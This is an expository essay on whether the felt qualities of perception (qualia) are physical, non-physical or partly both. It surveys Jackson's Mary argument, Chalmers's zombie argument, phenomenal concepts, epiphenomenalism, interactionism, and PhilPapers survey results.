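# Are the Qualities of Perceptual Experience Physical, Non-Physical, or Partly Both?

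## The question and the possible answers

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness present when someone sees a ripe tomato, the sting of a cut, or the taste of liquorice. Philosophers mostly agree on these examples but disagree about what qualia are. Some hold that the redness is a state of the brain, others that it is a property of the tomato, and others that it is something non-physical. A smaller group holds that a quale has one physical part and one non-physical part. The dispute belongs to the mind–body problem, the question of how minds relate to brains and bodies. C. S. Peirce brought the word "quale" into philosophy in 1866, and C. I. Lewis gave it roughly its present use in 1929.

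One case illustrates most of the difficulties. A woman sees a ripe tomato. Light from it reaches her eyes, her visual system responds, and she has an experience with a distinctive redness. A month later, in bed with a fever, she hallucinates a tomato, and she cannot tell the hallucination from the earlier sighting by how it seems to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* lists hallucinations among the standard examples of experiences with qualia. So she has experienced redness twice, although she has seen a tomato only once. Philosophers call what an experience is like for the person who has it its "phenomenal character", and as far as she can tell, her two experiences have the same phenomenal character.

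### What "quale" means

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Michael Tye distinguishes a broad sense of the word from three narrower ones. In the broad sense, qualia are the qualities a person notices when she attends to what her experience is like, and together they make up its phenomenal character. Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that qualia in this sense exist.

The sense-datum sense of "qualia" comes from a theory on which seeing is like looking at an inner, non-physical picture. On that theory, the woman directly sees a red patch in her mind, called a sense-datum, and qualia are the features of that patch. Lewis used the word this way in 1929.

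In the intrinsic sense, qualia are features that an experience has in itself, beyond what it represents, and no inner picture is involved. A person can detect them by introspection, and they alone determine what the experience is like. They could in principle change while the experience still represented the same red tomato. Thomas Nagel, Christopher Peacocke and Ned Block have believed in qualia of this kind, and Tye regards this as perhaps the most common use of the term in recent years.

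Daniel Dennett uses "qualia" in the strictest sense, to mean intrinsic features of experience that are non-physical, that cannot be put into words, and that the person having them cannot be mistaken about.

When Dennett denies that there are qualia, someone who understands the word in the broad sense will take him to deny that anybody feels anything. Representationalists, who hold that an experience's phenomenal character consists in what the experience represents, can cause a milder confusion of the same kind, because they reject qualia in the intrinsic sense but can accept them in the broad one. Only the broad sense leaves it fully open whether qualia are physical. The narrower senses settle part of the question in advance, since sense-data and Dennett's qualia are non-physical by definition.

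Colour words can mislead because people use them differently. In *Two types of qualia theory*, Pär Sundström (2014) asks readers to focus on the quality that stands out when one looks at something red, and to leave open whether it belongs to the tomato, the experience or nothing at all. He observes that some people use "red" for that quality wherever it turns out to belong. Others would, if necessary, use the word for something else so that everyday sentences like "tomatoes are red" stay true.

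Suppose Anna thinks the quality belongs to experiences and uses "red" for that quality. She will say that experiences are red and tomatoes are not. Ben has the same theory but wants to preserve everyday speech, so he uses "red" for some surface property of tomatoes, such as the way they reflect light, and says that tomatoes are red and experiences are not. Clara thinks the quality is on the tomato, and she describes it in the same words as Ben. So we can't tell where people think the quality is just from what they call red. A technical term does not help, because Ben and Clara can both adopt a word like Peacocke's "red-prime" and use it for different things. Sundström finds that William Robinson, a contemporary philosopher, talks like Anna, and that John Locke, at least in some passages, talks like Ben.

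### What "physical" means

Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several accounts of this dependence. On one common account, no two possible situations could differ psychologically without differing physically. If that is right, a physical duplicate of the woman in duplicate surroundings would also see red. Philosophers call a physical duplicate with no experience a zombie, and a physicalist has to hold that zombies are impossible.

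All this depends on what "physical" means. Daniel Stoljar (2001) proposed two conceptions. On the theory-based conception, physical properties are the ones that physicists' theories describe. On the object-based conception, they are the properties that a complete account of the inner nature of physical objects would have to include. In *Notes on Daniel Stoljar's "Two Conceptions of the Physical"*, exapologist (2008) explains that the two sets of properties differ because physical theory describes only dispositions and relations, that is, what things do and how they relate to other things. If matter also has a nature apart from what it does, physical theory leaves it out. *Two Challenges That Categorical Properties Pose to Physicalism* calls this gap "the Problem of Incompleteness".

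The choice between the two conceptions decides some disputes outright. Stoljar's abstract, which Feel Philosophy's *Explaining supervenience* (2006) reprints, sets out four claims that cannot all be true:

1. If physicalism is true, a priori physicalism is true. (A priori physicalism is the stronger view that someone who knew every physical truth could work out every truth about experience by reasoning alone.)
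2. A priori physicalism is false.
3. If physicalism is false, epiphenomenalism is true. (Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience has no effects on the physical world.)
4. Epiphenomenalism is false.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply that physicalism is false. Claim 3 then implies that experience has no effects, which contradicts claim 4. Stoljar avoids the contradiction by arguing that no single meaning of "physical" makes both claim 2 and claim 3 plausible.

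Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary shows why. Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room, then walks out and sees her first ripe tomato. Most people judge that she learns something new. On the theory-based conception, she already knew all the physical facts, so her discovery supports claim 2. But claim 3 is then no longer well supported, because what she discovers may be part of the inner nature of the matter whose behaviour physicists describe, and that nature could have physical effects. On the object-based conception, Mary's books left out some physical facts, namely those about the inner nature of matter, so her discovery is no evidence for claim 2. Claim 3 is plausible on this conception, because it is hard to see how anything wholly outside the nature of physical things could move them.

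A third option defines the physical by ideal physics, meaning whatever physical theory is true of the world. This raises a different problem for the Mary case. It is easy to believe that a master of today's science would not know what red is like, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on physicalism concedes that it is much harder to judge what a master of ideal physics would know.

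### Where the redness is

"Where is the redness?" can be a question about what kind of thing has the redness, or is it, or a question about its location. People confuse the two because an answer to one sounds like an answer to the other. Someone who replies "in the head" has named a place but has not said whether the thing there is physical. Property dualists hold that a physical being, such as a person with a brain, also has non-physical properties, so they can attribute a non-physical redness to the brain. "On the tomato" also leaves the matter open, because the colour of the skin might be a way of reflecting light or some further property that plays no part in physics.

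Where redness seems to be is a separate question. In the kitchen it seems to be on the table, an arm's length away. In the fever it also seems to be out there, though nothing in the room is red. One response is that nothing has the quality in either case. Experience presents tomatoes as having it, but they don't. Sundström lists Edward Averill, David Chalmers and Adam Pautz as holding this view. On this view, the question of where redness is has no answer, because nothing is red in the relevant sense. Some philosophers also take the difficulty of finding redness anywhere in the brain as a sign that it is non-physical.

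### Red, and the awareness of red

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that an experience of red has two distinct elements, the red and somebody's experiencing it. Contemporary philosophers who accept this distinction call the first a sensible quality, which is the red considered apart from anyone's awareness of it. They call the second an awareness relation, which links the perceiver to the quality and makes it felt. Some call this relation acquaintance. The question "Are qualia physical?" then becomes two questions, whether the sensible quality is physical and whether the awareness relation is physical, so there are four possible answers.

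| | Awareness relation physical | Awareness relation non-physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible quality physical** | Red is, for example, the way the tomato's skin reflects light. To be aware of it is to have a brain state that reliably indicates it. | Red is a physical property, but a full physical description of the woman and the tomato would leave out her awareness of it. |
| **Sensible quality non-physical** | Red is a quality missing from physical theory. To be aware of it is to stand in some ordinary physical or functional relation to it. | Red is missing from physical theory, and so is the woman's awareness of it. |

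The top-left cell is physicalist throughout, and its physical relation is what philosophers call tracking. The bottom-right cell is non-physicalist throughout; a sense-datum theorist who takes awareness to be a further non-physical fact belongs there. The remaining cells, top right and bottom left, hold the composite views. These can appeal to a philosopher who finds nothing mysterious in the colour of a tomato but cannot believe that awareness of the colour is a matter of brain states indicating things. Another philosopher may think that awareness is the sort of thing brains could do, but find redness itself hard to explain physically.

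How a view is classified depends on what "physical" means. Panqualityists hold that the inner nature of matter consists of qualities, perhaps including redness, that can exist without anyone experiencing them. Many also hope to show that awareness consists of physical relations. On the theory-based conception, the qualities are non-physical, which puts these panqualityists at the bottom left. On the object-based conception, the same qualities are physical because they belong to the nature of physical things, so the view moves to the top left, although its claims about tomatoes and people stay the same.

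A quality or relation is irreducible if it is not identical with anything physical or functional and cannot be analysed in those terms. This alone does not make it non-physical. Mass, for example, may resist analysis into anything simpler, but nobody concludes that it is non-physical. So a philosopher who argues that awareness is irreducible needs a further argument to show that it is non-physical.

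Two positions have no place in the table. One rejects the split. Robinson holds that experiences are literally made up of qualities like red, so that the colour which seems to be on the tomato "is in fact a kind of consciousness". On his view, the existence of that red is itself a conscious event, so there is no separate awareness to add. Someone who identifies the woman's red quale with a single state of her visual cortex can also reject the split, so rejecting it does not settle whether the quality is physical or non-physical.

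The other position denies that qualia exist. Illusionists hold that introspection misleads people, so that the woman's experience seems to have a special felt redness that nothing actually has. On this view there is no quality to classify in the table, and we need to explain why people are so sure there is one.

### Five tests

Every proposal has to face the same demands, and the tomato case raises all of them.

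- It should explain how experience seems. The redness strikes the woman as a feature of the tomato, out on the table, and not as a feature of her own mind.
- It should allow for hallucination, where the redness seems just the same and there is no tomato.
- It should fit what neuroscientists know about the brain, on whose workings the colours a person experiences closely depend.
- It should leave qualia some effect on behaviour, since the woman appears to reach for the tomato partly because of how red it looks.
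- It should explain why red feels as it does, and why the state of her brain comes with this feel "rather than like that", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it, or with no feel at all.

These demands conflict. Redness seems to be a property of the tomato, but hallucination counts against this, because people can experience redness when nothing red is there. The demand that redness affect behaviour favours physicalism. The usual argument relies on causal closure, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, which appears to leave no role for a non-physical redness. The demand to explain the feel of red favours non-physicalism, because no list of neural events seems to explain why those events feel reddish. Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why there are such feelings the hard problem of consciousness.

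### How philosophers divide

The best figures on philosophers' views come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 academic philosophers completed, about 23 per cent of those invited. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 per cent towards non-physicalism, with the rest undecided or favouring some other answer. At least for philosophy, these figures do not support the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's description of physicalism as "a near-universal position" in cognitive science and philosophy. Leaving aside "other" answers, 67 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of mind favoured physicalism, against 61 per cent of other respondents. In a set of departments comparable with those in the first survey, the split had barely changed since 2009.

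Non-physicalism is a family of views that includes dualism, idealism (reality is fundamentally mental) and panpsychism (even the basic constituents of matter have some form of consciousness), according to Mørch's *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023). *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) estimates that roughly three quarters of the survey's non-physicalists were dualists and one quarter were panpsychists.

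More specific questions, which fewer people answered, show a less tidy picture.

| Question | Answers accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5% |
| Perceptual experience | representationalism 39.3%, disjunctivism 15.7%, qualia theory 15.1%, sense-datum theory 5.0% |
| Zombies | conceivable but impossible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4% |
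| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | yes 62.4%, no 29.8% |

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, identity theorists equate it with a type of brain state, and eliminativists deny that consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive it, exists. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are fundamentally different kinds of state, even when the person cannot tell them apart. The majority who see a hard problem is too large to consist of non-physicalists alone, so many physicalists must see one too. The 15.1 per cent figure for "qualia theory" is misleading if "qualia" is read in the broad sense. The option is a rival to representationalism, so it must mean qualia in something like the intrinsic sense, and the other 85 per cent were not denying that tomatoes look red to them.

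For a newer survey of neuroscientists, *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (2026), Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues wrote to some 280,000 researchers in the spring of 2025 and analysed 2,657 replies. About 64 per cent agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, 37 per cent agreed with a statement of dualism, and 38 per cent expected neuroscience to explain subjective experience. Respondents rated each statement separately, and 43 per cent agreed that mental activity is not entirely reducible to the nervous system. That share and the 64 per cent add up to more than 100 per cent, so some respondents agreed with both a claim and its denial. The response rate was below 2 per cent, and people who care about the mind–brain problem were probably more likely to answer. Laypeople also gave mixed answers in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and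 Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), where they generally treated digestion as physical but were much less sure about consciousness.

The PhilPapers survey did not have separate questions about sensible qualities and our awareness of them, so its results don't show how many philosophers hold a composite view. Someone who thinks colours are physical and awareness is non-physical would presumably have chosen "non-physicalism", and so would someone who thinks the reverse.

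## Non-physical qualities: property dualism

Property dualists think that the woman who sees the tomato consists of ordinary matter, but that the redness of her experience is a non-physical property. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, compares such properties with mass and electric charge. Physicists do not explain charge by anything more basic, but accept that some particles have it and look for the laws that govern it. Chalmers argues that if the physical facts do not settle the facts about experience, we should also treat experience, or some simpler ingredient of it, as fundamental and look for "psychophysical laws" that connect it with physical states.

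Perhaps one such law is that anyone whose visual system is in a certain state S has an experience with this redness. Chalmers does not propose a law this specific, but he expects scientists to infer simple laws from the correlations they find. Light from the tomato puts the woman's visual system into S in the kitchen, and the fever does so when she is in bed. The law applies both times, so her experience has the redness both times, and the bedroom need not contain anything red. Hallucination is therefore no difficulty for property dualists, and they can accept whatever neuroscientists discover about how colour experience depends on the brain.

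The non-physical property here belongs to the woman or to her experience. It is distinct from the red that seems to be on the tomato. Some philosophers, including Chalmers, think nothing really has that red.

Earlier, sense-datum theorists attributed the redness to an object in the woman's mind, the sense-datum. Frank Jackson once held this theory, but in *Mind and Illusion* he objects that a red item in the mind does not by itself represent anything about the world. For example, someone who holds up a red card may mean that the car he saw was that colour, or that it was not. Property dualists keep the non-physical quality without positing the extra object.

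Property dualists also think the link between S and redness could have failed to hold, much as gravity could have been stronger than it is. Saul Kripke put this in terms of creation, saying that after God had made all the physical things, he had more work to do to add experience. The two best-known arguments for property dualism are meant to show that this extra work would have been necessary.

### What Mary learns

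Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, began with an imaginary man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he can later sort them into the same two groups. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one, and to him they are as different as yellow and blue. Scientists could find out exactly how his eyes and brain separate the wavelengths and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then transplanted his visual system into someone else, people would expect to learn what it looks like. But the scientists already had all the physical information about Fred, so Jackson concluded that physical information leaves something out.

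Mary, in her black-and-white room, does the same job with an ordinary colour. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. Before she leaves the room, there is something about other people that she does not know, because she learns it when she sees a ripe tomato.
3. So some facts about other people are not physical facts.

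Mary's "physical" knowledge includes the finished versions of physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, along with what causes each brain state and what each one does. The argument concerns other people's experiences because Mary's own experience of red is new, and she could not be expected to know facts about it before it happened. But her neighbours had been seeing red things all her life, and their experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and unknown to her. Jackson adds that she will not feel she could have worked it out by being more logical.

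Paul Churchland objected that the argument proves too much. If a dualist lectured Mary on black-and-white television about qualia and their laws, she would still learn something when she left, so the same reasoning would show that dualism is false. Jackson replied that black-and-white lessons can convey all of physics, but there is no reason to think they can convey everything about qualia. This is a fair answer to Churchland, but Jackson's argument still relies on the claim that words and diagrams can convey every physical fact. Owen Flanagan denies this. He grants that Mary knows everything the basic sciences can express, but holds that seeing red is still a physical event. He then has to explain what makes a fact physical if no physical science can state it.

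David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow gave a different reply. They accept that something important happens to Mary, but they think she gains know-how and no new information. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it on sight. In the same way, someone could know every fact about bicycles and still gain a skill by learning to ride one.

Jackson answered by imagining that Mary sees the tomato and decides that she now knows what other people's experiences are like, then remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds and worries that she is generalising from a single case. She goes back and forth, but her abilities stay the same throughout, so Jackson thinks she must be wondering about a fact, not her abilities. A defender of Lewis could reply that Mary is wondering whether her own state matches other people's, and that her knowledge of brains would let her check. Jackson admitted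 that he could not prove that she gains more than abilities.

Fine shades are a bigger problem for Lewis and Nemirow. People can distinguish far more colours than they can name or remember. Suppose Mary's tomato is a precise shade, red-17. While she looks at it, she knows what it is like to see red-17. An hour later, someone shows her red-17 and red-18 side by side. She cannot tell which one she saw, and she cannot imagine red-17 as distinct from red-18. So she knew what red-17 was like without having the abilities that Lewis and Nemirow say make up this knowledge.

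Lewis's defenders could appeal instead to abilities that last only while Mary is looking at the shade, such as matching the tomato to a paint sample held beside it. But a machine can match samples too, whereas Mary seems able to match them because she knows how the shade looks. If so, her knowledge explains the ability and is not the same thing as it. The example is good evidence that knowing what a shade is like is more than being able to imagine, remember and recognise it. But Mary may have learned about something physical in a new way, so the example is not evidence that the shade, or her experience of it, is non-physical.

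### From conceiving of zombies to their possibility

Chalmers bases an argument on zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious beings but have no experience themselves. In this argument, P stands for the complete physical truth about the universe, and Q stands for some truth about experience, such as that the woman has a reddish experience.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
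2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

A situation is conceivable in this sense if careful reasoning alone could never rule it out. It is metaphysically possible if things really could have been that way, even if our laws of nature prevent it. Chalmers thinks the laws of our world prevent zombies, but his argument requires only that zombies could have existed in a world with different psychophysical laws, or none.

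Daniel Dennett and others deny that zombies are conceivable on careful reflection. They hold that once scientists have explained the functions of discriminating, remembering and reporting colours, nothing remains to explain. Dennett compares believers in the hard problem to an imaginary vitalist who insists that biologists have explained reproduction, growth and metabolism but not life. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that real vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could reproduce or repair itself. They did not accept that it could and then ask why it was also alive. People do ask the parallel question about experience, so the comparison with vitalism gives Dennett little support. He needs a direct argument that explaining the functions explains everything.

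The most popular answer in the PhilPapers survey was that zombies are conceivable but not possible. Defenders of this view point out that for centuries people could conceive that water was not H2O, since nothing in the idea of water ruled it out, yet water could not have been anything else. Perhaps the redness of an experience is a brain state in the same way, and people can conceive of one without the other only because they think of the same thing in two different ways.

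Chalmers replies that there is always a possibility close to what we conceive. Someone who conceives that water is not H2O is thinking of a possible world where the clear liquid in the rivers is some other substance, which philosophers call XYZ. The only mistake is to call that liquid "water". If zombies are like this, people who think they are conceiving of a zombie must be misdescribing some possible being. They can hardly be wrong about its lack of experience, because a being with something that felt like a reddish experience would have a reddish experience, whereas a liquid can look like water without being water.

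We could still be mistaken about the physical side of the zombie world we imagine. Perhaps it shares only the structure of our world, the part that physicists describe, and its matter has a different inner nature. If that difference explains why the beings in it have no experience, then the inner nature of our matter helps make up consciousness. This view is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, and Chalmers accepts that his argument leaves room for it. The zombie argument therefore shows at most that either physicalism as usually understood is false or Russellian monism is true.

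Physicalists who take neither option have to say that brain states and experience are necessarily connected in a way that has no parallel elsewhere. Chalmers thinks they say this only to save physicalism. Jackson agrees that the comparison with water and similar cases fails, although he now defends physicalism. In his example, we identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules because we already know what temperature does and discover that molecular energy does it. Without that prior understanding, we could just as well have concluded that gases contain fast molecules and have no temperature. So Jackson thinks physicalists have to show how someone could in principle work out the facts about experience from the physical facts.

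In 1982 Jackson believed that qualia were non-physical, but even then he ranked the zombie argument below the knowledge argument. The zombie argument depends on an intuition about what is possible, and some people sincerely do not have it. He hoped that more people would accept the knowledge argument's claim that Mary learns something.

### A new concept of an old property

One physicalist reply applies to both the Mary and zombie arguments. According to this reply, Mary has a scientific concept of the brain state S while in the room. When she leaves, she gains a second concept of S, a "phenomenal concept", which people normally get only by being in that state. She knew about the property all along, as someone might know a great deal about a novelist before discovering that the novelist is her neighbour.

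The reply also explains why zombies seem possible. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* points out that however much someone knows in physical or functional terms, she can always think that all of it might be true and *this* feeling still be missing. If her concept of the feeling has no logical connection with her physical concepts, she can think so whether or not the feeling is physical.

Physicalists differ about what makes these concepts special. Brian Loar compared them to the concept a walker forms of a kind of cactus that she can recognize on sight but knows nothing else about. John Perry and others compared them to "now" and "I", since someone with a complete history of the world might still not know what time it is. David Papineau thinks that a phenomenal concept contains the state it is about, roughly as quotation marks contain a word.

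Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. For any feature of our concepts that is supposed to explain the gap, he asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack it.

- If we can, then the physical facts do not explain why we have the feature. Physicalists have closed one gap by opening another.
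- If we cannot, then zombies have the feature too. But zombies, Chalmers argues, do not know what we know about experience. So the feature does not explain how we come to know it.

Chalmers's example is Zombie Mary, who leaves her own black-and-white room and sees a tomato. She gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so unlike Mary, she can't find out what it is like. Chalmers concludes that if Mary and Zombie Mary have the same kinds of concepts, something else must explain this difference.

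Katalin Balog suggests that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states and the sentence is true. Chalmers imagines two zombies debating whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function. He thinks it is plausible that the zombie who denies this is right, whereas the corresponding speaker in our world would be wrong. Murillo-Lara objects to Chalmers's use of zombies for a different reason, which is that zombies lack a whole kind of mental state that people have. If a being needs all our psychological attributes to share our situation, it is no surprise that zombies do not share it, and the comparison cannot show that phenomenal concepts fail to explain our situation.

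The disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Chalmers wants one that shows, from the physical facts, why people must have the concepts and knowledge they do. Physicalists who believe in brute necessary connections between brain and experience can accept less, and they can say that Zombie Mary is impossible, so what she lacks is no evidence about Mary. Their position is consistent, but they have to reject the step from conceivability to possibility before phenomenal concepts can help them, so phenomenal concepts give them no independent reason to reject it.

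### Jackson changes his mind

Philosophers have published more than a thousand papers about what Mary did or did not know, according to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine. Jackson now thinks his argument is unsound. In *Mind and Illusion* he writes, "I have capitulated," and says that science points strongly towards physicalism and that the interesting question is where arguments like his go wrong.

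His answer is that people confuse a property that an experience represents with one that something actually has. When the woman hallucinates a tomato, her experience represents something red in front of her. Nothing in the room needs to be red for this to happen, just as no fairies need to exist for a child to believe in them. If the redness seems to have no place in the physical world, a physicalist can reply that nothing has it and that experience only represents things as having it.

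Jackson also explains why redness would seem non-physical. Colour vision may have evolved to help animals find food against a background of forest. The light-reflecting properties that edible things share are complicated, and a scientist would need many measurements to find them. Colour vision detects them at a glance, as quickly as we see that something is round. So people take colour to be a simple, obvious feature of surfaces. Since no physical feature fits that description, they conclude that colour is something beyond the physical.

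Jackson still has to explain how seeing red differs from merely believing that something is red. He thinks visual experience has a feel because of how it represents. It represents colour, shape, position and movement all together and without any intermediary such as a written sentence, it represents things as acting on the perceiver from where they are, and it affects beliefs in its own characteristic way. When Mary sees the tomato, she enters a state of this kind for the first time. Jackson holds that knowing what the state is like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine it, so he ends up agreeing with Lewis and Nemirow. He also notes, in a discussion of concepts, that a person's ability to remember and identify a shade like red-17 may be very short-lived, so he faces the problem of fine shades as well.

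In a January 2025 interview, *Conversation with Frank Jackson*, Sobrado (2025) asked Jackson whether anything about experience still troubled him. Jackson said that he feels the force of his earlier views and sometimes has to remind himself of the case for the new one. He now holds that mental states are brain states that play the right functional role. He thinks colour experience represents surfaces as having positions in a space of similarities, which is why pink has to seem to lie between red and white. Mary could calculate those positions in her room, and after leaving it she can recognise them by looking. Sobrado replied that the problem of experience was still there. Property dualists will agree with Sobrado, because they think an experience has a feel in addition to what it represents, which Jackson now denies.

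### What the redness does

The main problem for property dualists is to say what the redness does. The woman sees the tomato, it looks deliciously red, and she reaches for it. Physicalists use this ordinary event to argue against dualism:

1. The redness of her experience is one of the causes of her hand's movement.
2. The movement has a sufficient physical cause. Neurons in her brain fire, signals travel down her arm and muscles contract, and earlier physical events are enough to bring all this about.
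3. The movement does not have two separate causes, each of them sufficient without the other.
4. So the redness must be the physical cause or a part of it, and is therefore physical.

Step 2 is an instance of causal closure. A property dualist has to reject one of the first three steps. Few reject step 3, although Chalmers lists the option. Those who do have to say that the redness and the neurons each suffice to move the hand, like two bullets that hit a victim's heart at the same moment. A psychophysical law could explain why the two causes always occur together. But the hand would still have moved without the redness, so it is hard to see what the redness contributes.

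#### Qualia have no effects

The first answer, epiphenomenalism, rejects step 1. Jackson defended a version of it in 1982. He claimed only that the qualia of mental states make no difference to the physical world, not that mental states as a whole do nothing.

Jackson replied to three objections to his view that qualia do not cause behaviour. The first is that it seems obvious that the hurtfulness of pain makes people avoid it. Jackson replied that one event can regularly follow another without being caused by it. In a Western, John Wayne's head jerks back on the screen whenever Lee Marvin's fist swings at it, but the projector causes both images. The second objection is that qualia could not have evolved if they were useless. Jackson replied that evolution can preserve a useless trait that comes with a useful one. Polar bears have heavy coats, which slow them down, because warm coats are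 heavy. The third objection is that we could not infer other people's qualia from their behaviour if qualia did not cause it. Jackson replied that someone who reads a football result in *The Times* can infer that *The Telegraph* reported it too, because the match caused both reports. In the same way, one can reason from behaviour to the brain processes that cause it, and from those to the qualia they also cause.

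These replies are good as far as they go, but Mary raises a harder problem. When she sees the tomato, she gasps and says, "So that's what it's like." If epiphenomenalism is true, the redness did not make her gasp or speak. Zombie Mary would gasp at the same moment and say the same words. We ordinarily think that people learn about things because those things affect them. If the redness had no effect on Mary, she cannot have learned anything from it. This undermines Jackson's original position, because he used her discovery to show that redness is non-physical and then denied that it had any physical effects, including on the brain processes that led her to announce the discovery.

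Jackson could reply that the redness causes Mary's new belief, since he allowed that qualia might affect other mental states. But if the belief is a state of her brain, the redness has a physical effect after all. If the belief is non-physical, it cannot make her say anything without having a physical effect itself.

Chalmers suggests that an epiphenomenalist should reject the idea that knowledge always needs a causal link to what is known. He proposes that a red experience is part of the belief that one is having a red experience. Mary's belief contains the redness and Zombie Mary's does not, so they have different beliefs even though they say the same words. This would explain how Mary can be right and justified, but not why her words match her experience. If the psychophysical laws were different, people with the same brains as ours could say the same things we do, but have experiences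 like our experiences of green when they say "red". On the epiphenomenalist view, it looks like luck that our world is not like that. Chalmers admits this but still regards the view as coherent, though inelegant and hard to believe.

#### Qualia act on the brain

Interactionists reject step 2 and accept that the redness helps to move the hand. Critics often object that physics rules this out, but Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics leaves room for it.

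In the standard version of the theory, a system is often in a superposition, a combination of several states that changes smoothly and predictably. When someone makes a measurement, the system jumps at random into one of those states. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, but everyone agrees that observation by a conscious person does. An interactionist can therefore propose that consciousness causes the jump. Chalmers sketches how this might work if conscious experiences can never be in superposition. When the woman's brain was about to enter a superposition of a state that goes with seeing red and one that goes with seeing brown, only one of the two experiences would be selected, and her brain would settle into the matching state.

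Other interpretations of quantum mechanics give consciousness no role, so this is only a possibility. It also gives the redness an odd sort of influence. If the jumps follow the usual quantum probabilities, the experience helps to settle which random outcome occurs but does not make reaching any more likely. If the redness does make reaching more likely, the quantum probabilities are wrong, and physicists should in principle be able to detect the difference in brains. Chalmers says there is little direct evidence of behaviour that physical causes cannot wholly explain.

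Chalmers has also raised a more general difficulty. If neuroscientists found real gaps in the physical workings of the brain, and discovered non-physical particles, "psychons", that fill them, they could still describe how psychons push neurons about without mentioning any feeling. The question of what the feeling adds would then arise again. An interactionist can reply that the feeling is the psychon's inner nature and does the pushing. But a Russellian monist can say the same about ordinary matter, without needing any gaps in physics.

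#### Closure is less certain than experience

Langsam (2001), in *Strategy For Dualists*, compares how sure we are of the claims on each side, rather than looking for a gap in the brain's physical causes. The dualist's central claim is that consciousness is a simple property, meaning that it is not made up of other properties and does not consist in causing anything. Langsam thinks that each of us observes this constantly. Causal closure is a theory about all physical effects, past, present and future, including those nobody has studied, and he says that physicalists assume it without argument. He concludes that if the two conflict, we should keep the dualist's claim because it rests on observation.

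This argument has two weak points. First, a physicalist needs only the claim that movements such as the woman's reach have sufficient physical causes, which is much more modest than closure for the whole universe and is the sort of thing physiologists study. Second, the woman observes that she has an experience of redness, but whether it is simple is a further question. A property can seem simple to someone who has no access to its parts, and Langsam accepts that observation can mislead.

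Langsam says he will take the possibility of error seriously only if physicalists can plausibly explain why dualism seems true. He rejects Papineau's explanation, that dualists confuse using an experience with mentioning it, because it implies that dualists are stupid. Jackson's account of colour vision doesn't imply this. It implies that people take redness to be simple because vision detects something complicated very fast. If that account is even roughly right, it provides the explanation Langsam asked for, and the comparison between observation and theory no longer clearly favours dualism. If it fails, Langsam has a reasonable case for doubting closure, but he still has to say where in the brain the redness makes a difference.

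In 2003 Chalmers did not commit to an answer. He gave some credence to epiphenomenalism, interactionism and Russellian monism. He found Russellian monism the most appealing in some ways, but largely on aesthetic grounds, and he was unsure how much weight those should carry.

### Qualia in the head

Property dualists have often assumed that non-physical qualia have no location. Sinhababu (2023), in *Qualia share their correlates' locations*, argues that qualia are in the brain whether or not they are physical. He uses a quale's "correlate" to mean the brain activity that either is the quale or directly causes it.

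1. If something occurs at the same time as a physical event in every frame of reference, it occurs in the same place as that event.
2. Qualia occur at the same time as their correlates in every frame of reference.
3. So qualia occur in the same place as their correlates.

He counts "immediately after" as the same time and "right next to" as the same place, so that the argument also covers dualists who think that brain activity causes qualia a moment later. A frame of reference is, roughly, the point of view of an observer moving at a particular speed in a particular direction. Einstein showed that such observers can disagree about which events are simultaneous. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a railway line at the same moment, as measured by a farmer standing halfway between. In the frame of a passenger passing him on a very fast train, the bolt ahead really does strike first, even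 after she corrects for the time light takes to reach her. Observers can disagree about whether two events are simultaneous only when the events are in different places.

Suppose Michelle, in Chicago, looks at the sky, and her experience of blue occurs in Washington at exactly the same moment as its neural correlate occurs in her brain. For someone travelling fast enough from Chicago towards Washington, the experience comes before the brain activity that causes it. Neither physicalists nor dualists can accept this, and they can avoid it by locating the experience in Michelle's head.

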